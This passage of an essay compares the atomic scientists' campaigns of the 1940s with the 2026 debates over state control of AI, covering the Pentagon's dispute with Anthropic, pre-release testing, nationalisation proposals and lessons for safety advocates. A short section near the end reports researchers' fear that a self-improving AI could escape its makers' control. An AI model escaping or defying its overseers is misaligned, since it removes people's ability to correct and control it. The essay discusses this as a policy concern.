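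Government support for basic science grew slowly at first. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research*, the physicist Louis Ridenour complained to Lilienthal in 1948 that the AEC was neglecting basic science because it feared conservatives in Congress and the armed forces. If Groves had done the same, he wrote, "I should long ago have attacked him publicly." The AEC's research director had only $10 million for that year and was afraid of spending it on weak projects. Support grew considerably afterwards, but scientists became more dependent on government money, so losing a clearance or displeasing an official did them more harm.

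The General Advisory Committee gave scientists a legal right to advise the people who ran the atomic programme, which they had lacked in 1945. Its influence on weapons policy fell after 1950, and Oppenheimer left it in 1952, but the committee continued. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Eisenhower created a science advisory committee in the White House. Bethe and Rabi pressed, as advisers, for a ban on nuclear tests, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all tests except those underground. Nixon dismantled the White House system in the early 1970s, after a few of its members publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

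## How close the United States is to a state AGI project

As of December 2026, the United States has no state AGI project. Private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models, and the federal government mostly buys and tests them. But in 2026, officials punished one company for refusing the Pentagon's terms, interfered with the release of two companies' models, and discussed taking shares in AI companies.

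Governments can control a technology in several ways, and the atomic programme provides precedents for most of them.

| Form of control | What the government can do | Atomic precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Buy access to models or pay for research, on terms both sides accept | Columbia's $40,000 contract for reactor work in 1940 |
| Licensing | Stop a company from building or releasing a model without permission | Private power reactors, which needed an AEC licence from 1954 |
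| Direction | Decide what a company builds, while the company supplies the staff and skills | DuPont's work at Hanford under Groves |
| Part-ownership | Hold shares in a company and perhaps vote them | None |
| Public ownership | Own the models and the computers that run them | The AEC's ownership of bombs and fissionable material |

Only government direction and public ownership clearly amount to a state AGI project. A licensing agency that can forbid a model still has no power to order one built, and a small shareholding gives the government some of the profits without much say over the work.

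### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

AI researchers in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The idea reached a wider public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a long essay predicting one. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes this recommendation and criticises the comparison. The Commission's plan was more modest than the name suggests. Congress would fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies national priority, but the Commission did not propose that the government own the models.

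*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examined in more detail how such a project might work. It drew on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals, and warned that a national project would not be easy to set up or keep secure.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the comparison more loosely when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to Oak Ridge in February 2025. His department now runs the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. According to NETL, one of the department's laboratories, the mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department has not set out to build AGI itself.

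The AI companies take part in Genesis as collaborators. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with the main chip and cloud companies. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that by July 2026 it had chosen nearly 300 research projects and its partners had promised more than $800 million in support. Private partners are now helping to pay for the government's programme, whereas in 1939 Szilard could not get a company to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite.

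Official language has become grander since then. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal use (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). Within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Under the order, "Super Intelligence" covers AI of any kind, so the force's name does not in itself mean that it is a crash programme to build superintelligence. On the day of the order, Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

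### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but it still prohibited the Pentagon from using Anthropic's model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the administration calls the Defense Secretary), told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant "supply chain risk", and three days later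 the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The ban also covered defence contractors using Claude for Pentagon work.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic sued, calling the designation an "unlawful campaign of retaliation".

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one designation unlawful. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after blacklisting it, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).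 On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude's continued use.

Anthropic has since asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

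The Pentagon could only stop buying from Anthropic and tell its contractors to do the same, which is roughly the power of a very large customer. It did not take over the company or compel it to change the model. But the label was a heavier penalty than losing a contract, and the Pentagon was able to impose it partly because a rival was willing to supply a similar product. Lin's remark suggests that the Pentagon still wanted Anthropic's work.

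### Who decides when a model comes out

On paper, developers can choose whether to give the government access to their models before release. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with several leading developers to test their models before release, according to EY. Trump's executive order of 2 June then set up a broader arrangement that lets companies give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days. Officials would use classified tests to decide which models qualify. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, but the final text, quoted by Tech Policy Press, rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), thought the order could still become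 a foundation for more substantial oversight.

The government was already doing more than the order implied. In June Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models, including Fable 5, because the government had ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals. Days later OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6's wide release at the administration's request. Officials soon lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. In early July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

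The administration therefore had some of the practical power of a licensing agency without a licensing law. A company that depends on federal contracts, or is about to sell shares to the public, has good reason to agree to a request it could legally refuse.

Both companies say they want Congress to set rules. OpenAI has written that "democratic governments," not "private companies acting alone," must decide on safeguards, and that no single lab should set the pace of innovation. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let regulators block a model capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. Regulators could not use this power to block models capable only of smaller disasters, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman mocks the bill as permission to kill up to 50 people. But limiting when regulators can block a release does not make all harm below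 the thresholds legal.

### The nationalisation debate of 2026

People discussed nationalising AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and again in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. By June, politicians of both parties were discussing some form of public ownership.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. His plan would collect the shares through a 50 per cent tax on the companies' stock and put them in a public wealth fund. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then arranged to meet him. Fortune reported that Altman also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support a stake as large as 50 per cent.

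The Trump administration was holding its own talks about a government stake in OpenAI. It had already bought into at least ten other companies, including the chipmaker Intel. The *Financial Times* reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent, though Reuters could not immediately verify this. OpenAI hoped other labs would give similar stakes, so that American households could share in the profits. Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration, and nobody had worked out how a company would legally transfer the shares, according to Quartz (2026). Public reports show no deal by early December.

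These proposals are mainly about money. A 5 per cent holding would give the government almost no control over what OpenAI builds. Sanders's plan could give it much more, depending on who voted the shares.

In June *Fortune* also questioned the finances, calling a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading labs, and that too many of them thought nationalisation could never happen in America.

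Adam Thierer made the fullest case against nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 8 June. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and a "soft" kind based on shares or profit-sharing. He argues that markets show which ideas work by letting many firms try them, but that once the government is a co-owner, officials have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also fears for free speech, since the government would have influence over a technology people use to communicate. He would deal with the risks through general regulation and spread the wealth through broad taxes.

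Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argued the opposite in November. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men who are already becoming part of the national security state, so he treats ownership as a question of sovereignty. He wants the government to seize the AI companies without paying their owners, and thinks it could use the Defense Production Act to do so.

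The Act seems a poor tool for that. It lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other business, which is closer to directing a company than to owning it. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 without Congress's approval, the Supreme Court ruled against him. Ackerman would need a new law, and probably a good deal of money, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

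Thierer's objection to officials choosing among technical approaches is fair, but his argument is mostly about innovation and wealth, so it is less persuasive to someone who agrees with Ackerman that the companies are building something too dangerous to own. Ackerman, however, gives little reason to think that a security state he distrusts would handle the same models more safely.

### Who holds the money, the computers and the skills

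In 1942 only the government could pay for the factories a bomb required. The Manhattan Project's total cost was very roughly $40 billion at today's prices. In May 2026 Anthropic alone was on course for nearly $47 billion in annual revenue and its first profitable quarter, although most of its competitors were still losing money. The companies rent or own the data centres and hold the trained models, so a government that wanted its own project would have to buy, copy or take what they have.

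This gives a few executives great power. Gibbons compares Altman and Amodei with a president who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because each can decide to release a model that other people might later use to harm millions. The comparison is loose, because executives answer to boards and investors, and the White House can interfere with their decisions, as it did in June.

Researchers have a different kind of power, which depends on how hard they are to replace. If a large group of them had refused to work on something in late 2026, they could probably still have caused serious delays. They may lose this power, because OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the company could keep working through a walkout that would delay it today.

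### Letters, resignations and votes

AI researchers started campaigning in public well before the government showed any sign of taking over. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter signed by many well-known researchers. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, though Thierer cites it as an extreme call for a global ban on development. The leading labs did not pause. That May hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement drew attention to the subject but proposed no specific action.

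Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Senators were receptive, but Congress did not create the agency, and Trump's June 2026 order ruled out using its authority for licensing. Unlike Philip Morrison, who went to the Senate in 1945 as a working physicist, Altman headed a company that the agency would regulate, which gave some listeners a reason to suspect his motives.

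A narrower campaign, to protect AI lab employees who speak out, got results. OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice in 2024 after it became public and drew criticism. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the labs to protect staff who raised concerns about risk. In 2025 California passed a law on advanced AI that included protections for such whistleblowers.

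Resignations have continued. In the autumn of 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The exchange was public, unlike Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos. But Ackerman notes that people outside the labs still cannot see what goes on inside them, and that some suspect such warnings are a sales pitch.

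The AI industry and safety advocates each backed campaign groups in the November 2026 midterm elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so it is hard to tell how much difference these groups made. Trump can still veto any AI bill the new Congress passes.

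## Lessons proposed for AI safety advocates, tested against the record

Arguments about AI now often cite the atomic scientists as an example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI policy. Most are about strategy, treaties and safety rules, and only a handful focus on the years when scientists were trying to influence their own government. Lessons from those years need some caution because they come from one technology, mostly one country, and a small group of people who took part in several campaigns. If two campaigns failed in the same way, the cause may be a mistake that one person, such as Szilard, made in both, rather than a generally flawed approach.

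### Check that the race is real before urging a state to enter it

Belfield proposes this lesson after comparing Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. In the late 1950s Ellsberg and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. A secret 1961 estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty. Belfield argues that in both cases well-meaning experts helped their country rush to build dangerous weapons because they had misjudged an enemy.

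The Manhattan Project after 1942 is his best evidence, since Germany had scaled back its effort and the project's leaders did little to find out. Ord describes a smaller case of the same problem. After Fermi's reactor worked in December 1942, American scientists worried that Germany might have had one for years and could use its radioactive products to poison Allied food supplies. By mid-1943 some of them were working out which isotopes would do the most damage inside the body, in case the United States wanted such a weapon too. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

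The 1939 letter counts against the lesson, at least in its simple form. Ord thinks it was reasonable to race Germany, which at first had more political support for the work and spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. If Szilard had been able to check, he would have learned of the secret meeting in Berlin and had a better argument for hurrying. Ord also thinks that if German officials had known in 1942 how well the Americans were doing, they would very likely have expanded their own project. Good information can therefore start a race as well as stop one. A more useful version of the lesson is to keep checking and to decide in advance what evidence would justify slowing down, which Groves never did.

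Some arguments for building the bomb didn't depend on Germany. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) studied Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to learn why scientists kept working on something they thought could destroy civilisation. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, decided in the spring of 1941 that some country was bound to build the bomb eventually. He started taking sleeping pills, and was still taking them every night 28 years later. No intelligence report could have refuted his argument, but it was a weaker reason to hurry than a German bomb expected within a year.

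People disagree just as much about China. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China is ahead because it has copied what made the original project work: talent and steady research funding. An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, rejects the idea that outpacing rivals brings safety, and points out that the German threat had largely faded while the Manhattan Project was still accelerating. Neither argument establishes what the Chinese government is doing now.

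Belfield suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where the largest computers are and what governments spend. The first method has worked before. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, took this as a sign of a bomb project and wrote to Stalin about it that April. Analysts can also test the models that rivals release, but not those they keep private. So this lesson carries over well, and AI safety advocates have more evidence than Szilard did. But the race among American companies doesn't show that Beijing has a crash programme to build AGI.

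### Set conditions before the state takes over

Belfield also tells experts not to give up their power too easily. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) similarly argues that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a moral and political responsibility. The more specific advice to set conditions in advance is an inference from what happened to the people who started the project.

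In 1939 Szilard and Einstein asked for ore, graphite and a friendly official, but did not ask for a say in what the government did with the results. Within two years officials had kept the refugees off the main committee and told all the atomic scientists to stay out of policy. Ord, citing Bush's diaries, writes that Bush imposed this rule partly to silence Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Both were American-born, well connected and essential to the work, so foreign birth cannot fully explain why scientists lost influence.

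Szilard probably couldn't have got any conditions, though. He had no official position, and the British findings would have reached Washington without him. The scientists also won their biggest victory, the McMahon Act, after the Army had been running the project for almost four years. Oppenheimer fits the lesson better. He insisted on weekly colloquia at Los Alamos when Groves badly needed the laboratory to succeed, and he got them. But the colloquia would help build the bomb faster, and Groves might have been much less willing to accept a condition that slowed the work.

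AI companies have more to bargain with than Szilard had, but competition between them weakens their position. Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon could use its model. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic and within hours had an agreement with OpenAI. A government would find conditions much harder to refuse if every possible supplier insisted on them.

Ord describes an early attempt at collective restraint of this kind. In March 1939 Szilard, Teller and Fermi met to decide whether to publish their results on the chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish but was outvoted, and said he would go along with the majority because this was a democracy. Their decision bound only the three of them, and Joliot, in Paris, published anyway.

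The lesson probably applies more strongly to AI than it did to the bomb, but for companies and large groups of researchers rather than individuals. It may not apply for long, because researchers will lose bargaining power if AI takes over their work.

### Confidential advice fails when it comes late and has no allies

This lesson is mainly an inference from the Franck Report and the Szilard petition. Both reached the War Department after the Interim Committee had recommended bombing Japan, and neither had a supporter with much influence there. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites, make a related argument from the early plans for international control, that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's ability to deliberate.

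Truman's diary is evidence of that damage. At Potsdam he wrote that the target would be "a purely military one", not women and children. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the American Institute of Physics that this entry, more than anything else, persuaded him that nobody had briefed Truman in detail on how the Army would use the bomb. If Wellerstein is right, the papers from Chicago might have told Truman something he did not know, though he might still have gone ahead with the bombing.

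Earlier advice was no more effective. Bohr, Bush and Conant raised the problem of an arms race almost a year before Hiroshima, and Bush and Conant had a sympathetic Secretary of War. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee, which had official standing, opposed the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to make one, but Truman overruled it.

The most successful advice in this history was a secret memorandum by two refugees with no standing in government. It started the British work that eventually persuaded Washington. Its writers, Frisch and Peierls, were telling a country at war how to get a weapon it wanted. Timing and allies matter, but whether the adviser is asking officials to do something or to refrain from it seems to matter more. People who want restraint usually need some way to make officials face consequences for ignoring them.

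Ord uses RAND as his model for officially commissioned advice, but it is an awkward example because Ellsberg and his colleagues there believed in the missile gap. They had access, time and official encouragement, but they relied on the same faulty intelligence as the people they advised.

For now, AI researchers can appeal to the public instead of relying on confidential advice. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican and called on the public to mobilise against arms races in AI and nuclear weapons. People inside a classified project could not easily have joined them. The lesson would therefore matter much more under a secret state project, but by then it would be too late to start looking for outside allies.

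### The best opening is a public law-making process

John Mark Hansen argues in The Atlantic that civilians should make the major decisions about a new technology through a transparent democratic process. He presents this principle as a legacy of the Chicago scientists. The tactical version of the lesson is an inference from the autumn of 1945: scientists have their best chance of winning when Congress is writing a law.

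This lesson fits the autumn of 1945 very well. The scientists who could not get a petition to the President in July had forced a House committee to reopen its hearings by October. They could now talk to reporters and to politicians who needed votes, though their arguments were no better than before.

Years of public argument failed in the scientists' next campaign, for international control, because Stalin did not answer to American voters. Nor did they control the outcome in Congress, where the process that kept serving officers off the Atomic Energy Commission also produced the secrecy category of restricted data and a death penalty provision. They had only about four good months to win a domestic law, from the appearance of the May–Johnson bill in October 1945 to news of the Canadian spy ring the following February. Zaidi and Dafoe, as Hatz reports, describe a longer period, from 1944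 to 1951, in which governments seriously considered proposals that would normally seem naive.

Advocates may not get a similar opening with AI. The War Department had to go to Congress in 1945 because it wanted a permanent peacetime organisation, which only a law could create. A president who wants to influence AI companies can do a lot with contracts, executive orders and informal requests, each of which may look too small to campaign against. But taking ownership of the companies would require money and almost certainly legislation. The lesson therefore applies well to a fight over nationalisation but poorly to a state project that grows gradually out of procurement.

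### Bring a specific bill, a sponsor and a coalition

This too is an inference, and its best support comes from 1946. By then the scientists had a bill to defend, two lawyers who understood it, a senator who chaired a committee, and churches, unions and women's groups that could reach people who had never thought about physics. When Vandenberg's first amendment threatened the bill, he rewrote the amendment within three weeks.

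The scientists had managed without most of this a few months earlier. In October 1945 they had no bill of their own, but their objections were enough to turn an almost finished bill into a public embarrassment. It may be easier to stop a bill than to pass one. A campaign that only wants to block something can probably start before it has agreed on an alternative.

A detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success either. The Acheson–Lilienthal report was worked out far more carefully than McMahon's first bill, and it had support inside the State Department. It still failed, partly because Baruch changed it and partly because of how the Soviet Union saw it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also cites, think the Soviets saw the resulting plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that does the same.

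Sponsors are also less dependable than they look. McMahon championed the scientists' campaign for civilian control of atomic energy in 1946, but in 1949 he was one of the hydrogen bomb's keenest supporters. He had never promised that civilian control would mean fewer bombs.

The AI campaigns so far fit the lesson loosely. Famous people signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but it didn't propose a bill, and the labs ignored it. Researchers who asked for something much narrower, protection for whistleblowers, got a state law. That request was also far easier to grant, so it's hard to know how much its specificity helped.

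Money makes coalitions harder for AI safety advocates to build than it did for the scientists of 1945, who largely funded themselves. AI companies now fund campaigns and draft their own bills, so potential allies may wonder whose interests a safety proposal serves. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who found that prominent Cold War scientists campaigned publicly for arms control while working privately for weapons makers. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, for example, became famous for an article in *Scientific American* against missile defence. According to Matias's summary, their first draft supported the system, the editors steered them towards opposing it, and both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Matias suggests asking how insiders got their knowledge and who gains from their claims. AI safety advocates should expect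 these questions, and it would help to have answers before they ask a union or a church to join them.

### Civilian control does not by itself produce restraint

This lesson is also an inference, based almost entirely on the Atomic Energy Commission, which rapidly multiplied the American nuclear stockpile under a civilian chairman.

Hansen is more positive, and thinks the system the scientists fostered has helped prevent any use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Truman's refusal in 1948 to hand the bombs to the armed forces supports this view, since a law the scientists had fought for made it easier for him to refuse. Both views can be right, because civilian control may have made the use of a bomb less likely without limiting the number of bombs. AI safety advocates therefore need to know which kind of restraint they want.

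Military control is a current proposal. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that the Army could again become the country's main integrator of science and defence. Advocates who dislike that idea might campaign for a civilian department to run the work instead, and they might be right to prefer one. But civilian companies already build AI, and they are going as fast as they can. A civilian department with orders to beat China would have much the same incentive to go fast.

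Giving a second person the power to refuse might do more. Gibbons points out that some members of Congress want to limit the President's authority to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having that authority, and that some other nuclear powers involve more than one person in the decision. The McMahon Act put a civilian in charge and gave nobody the power to overrule him. If a new law did the same for AGI, much would depend on who was president.

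### Expect a split between leaders and staff, and retaliation later

The quarrel over the May–Johnson bill is the clearest example of such a split. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence publicly endorsed a bill that many of their own staff were trying to defeat. The retaliation came later, against Condon and then Oppenheimer. The lesson is an inference from these events, and both halves need qualifying.

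Rank did not predict opinion very well. Compton sat on the Scientific Panel with the other three but would not sign their telegram, and some of the staff at Oak Ridge petitioned in favour of using the bomb. Retaliation did not follow opposition very closely either. The man who suffered most had supported the Army's bill. Ord writes that Groves went on to fire many of the people who signed Szilard's petition, but the surviving lists of signers don't show that anyone lost a job over it. The best-documented cases of retaliation came years later, when the Cold War had made old friendships look suspicious. That may be worse for campaigners, since nobody could have known in 1945 which associations would be dangerous in 1954.

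AI companies are split in a similar way. Philbrick (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for caring about safety. He then quit Anthropic too and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Yet Anthropic's chief executive keeps warning that AI could get out of control. Leaders and staff can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to keep building, much as Franck and Oppenheimer did in 1945.

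One explanation Tallarita gives for why people go on is that many who understand a danger never quite believe it will happen. The chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he didn't think it likely. Tallarita admits to doing the same. He read a book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 and says it hasn't meaningfully changed how he lives.

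A state project would make retaliation more serious. Coxon can criticise two companies and look for work at a third. If nearly all advanced AI research required a government clearance, an official could shut someone out of the field by withdrawing it. Condon found in 1954 that losing a clearance could affect even a university job. Laws that protect whistleblowers at private companies might not help, so advocates who expect a state project have a reason to ask now for protections that would also cover classified work.

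### How AI differs from the bomb

Several writers think the comparison does more harm than good. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects that when people are uncertain, they turn to history and find a story with a comforting end, in this case that the nuclear arms race was managed. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, calls the nuclear analogy counter-productive and prefers the Human Genome Project as a model for directing a new technology towards public benefit.

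Hatz offers a modest defense of the comparison. She argues that people can learn from a failed policy without assuming that the two technologies are alike, and that working out why a nuclear policy would not suit AI is itself useful. That seems right, as long as one asks which lesson each difference between the technologies affects.

**Private ownership.** Poneman's *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) argues that governments can no longer hope to monopolise AI as they did nuclear technology during the war. In a Caixin column, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026), Tooze says he thinks the danger is new because it came from the private sector, out of the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

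Private ownership strengthens the case for setting conditions early, because the government needs something it does not own. But it weakens the lesson about public law-making, since a company can make a major decision without asking Congress for anything. Hansen compares such private decisions with wartime secrecy. He argues that in both cases the public loses its right to take part in choices that the Met Lab scientists thought belonged to the public.

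Gibbons quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing a powerful general-purpose model that anyone can use and improve. The harm would come later, through users, and might include cyberattacks or biological weapons. Public release makes it easier to check how far ahead a rival is, but it also limits what civilian custody can achieve. While Truman could keep bombs in a vault, nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) can be freely downloaded, so control over a state project would not cover copies already outside it.

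**AI may have no single moment of use.** The bombing of Hiroshima showed the whole world in one morning what the atomic bomb was. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that the danger from AI is more like nuclear winter, the slow aftermath of a war, than like the war itself. If so, there may never be a single event that convinces everyone that something must be done.

The lack of a comparable shock in AI weakens the lesson about public law-making most, because the scientists' access to Congress depended on the attention Hiroshima had brought them. It also makes it hard to tell when confidential advice is late. Franck's group was trying to act before an attack that was weeks away, whereas an AI adviser may not know which decision is the important one until after it has been made. A shock could still come, and *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) raises the possibility in its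 title. Having a bill ready would then help a great deal, given how quickly the opportunity to legislate passed in 1946.

**Danger from the system itself.** An atomic bomb has no goals. Many AI researchers fear that a system able to improve itself could escape its makers' control and be dangerous even if nobody decided to use it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, rejects this fear as a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

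Scientists on the Manhattan Project had one worry of roughly this kind. In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything yet seen on earth, and might start a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the planet. Compton thought it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk. The physicists did more calculations and correctly concluded that it couldn't happen.

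Ord is glad that the 1942 group checked, but he is not very impressed by how they did it. Secrecy ruled out any external review, and the people doing the calculation wanted the bomb to be possible. He compares their calculation with one for a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, when Los Alamos scientists predicted an explosion equal to five million tons of TNT. The explosion was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Ord thinks the 1942 group should have had a separate team repeat the work, and another team whose only job was to argue against going ahead.

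If AI could escape control, the advice about races becomes more important, because the winning country might still lose everything. The case for setting conditions also gets stronger, and Ord's two teams are a fairly concrete example of what to ask for. Whether control is civilian or military matters less, because who gives the orders makes little difference if the system doesn't follow them. People who agree with Ball can ignore this part and keep the rest.

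### Welcoming, shaping or resisting state control

Safety advocates disagree about whether a state AGI project would be a good thing, and the atomic scientists' experience has something for each side.

Supporters of a state AGI project can point out that a government can call a halt, as Truman did when he stopped the atomic bombing of Japan with one order. A single national project might also end the race between American companies. But its secrets would be hard to keep. Ord reports estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its bomb, and he thinks the key ideas would leak from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos within about two months to two years. A government that planned to build AGI first and make it safe afterwards would then have almost no time to make it safe. Supporters therefore have good reason to insist on safety research from the beginning.

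People who want to **shape** a project from inside have more examples to follow. Oppenheimer got his colloquia, and the General Advisory Committee gave scientists a permanent right to be heard. Angry letters from outside helped get the Vandenberg amendment rewritten, which shows how much an insider's compromise can depend on outside pressure. But advisers who depended on the government could lose their positions for giving unwelcome advice, and Wilson's account of the Cold War suggests that others adjusted to what their funders wanted without being forced to.

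For those who would **resist**, the obvious model is the defeat of the May–Johnson bill, which shows that a broad, public campaign can beat the War Department and a President together. Rotblat's silent departure shows how little one person can do. The German project suggests that governments need enthusiastic experts before they will spend heavily on such work. By April 1942, three months before the Americans, German physicists had shown that their experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed. Heisenberg realised after the war that they could have used this result to argue for a huge expansion, but they didn't, and the project stayed small. An accident and a change in military priorities also held it back, and the physicists' silence may have had nothing to do with conscience.

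This would not encourage Tallarita, who thinks it extremely likely that somebody will build superintelligence if it is possible, for some of the same reasons that scientists built the bomb. Opponents of a state project also have to say who should develop AGI instead, or how to stop its development altogether. The atomic scientists are little help with that, because they fought over which part of the government should control atomic energy, and hardly any of them wanted to leave it to private companies.
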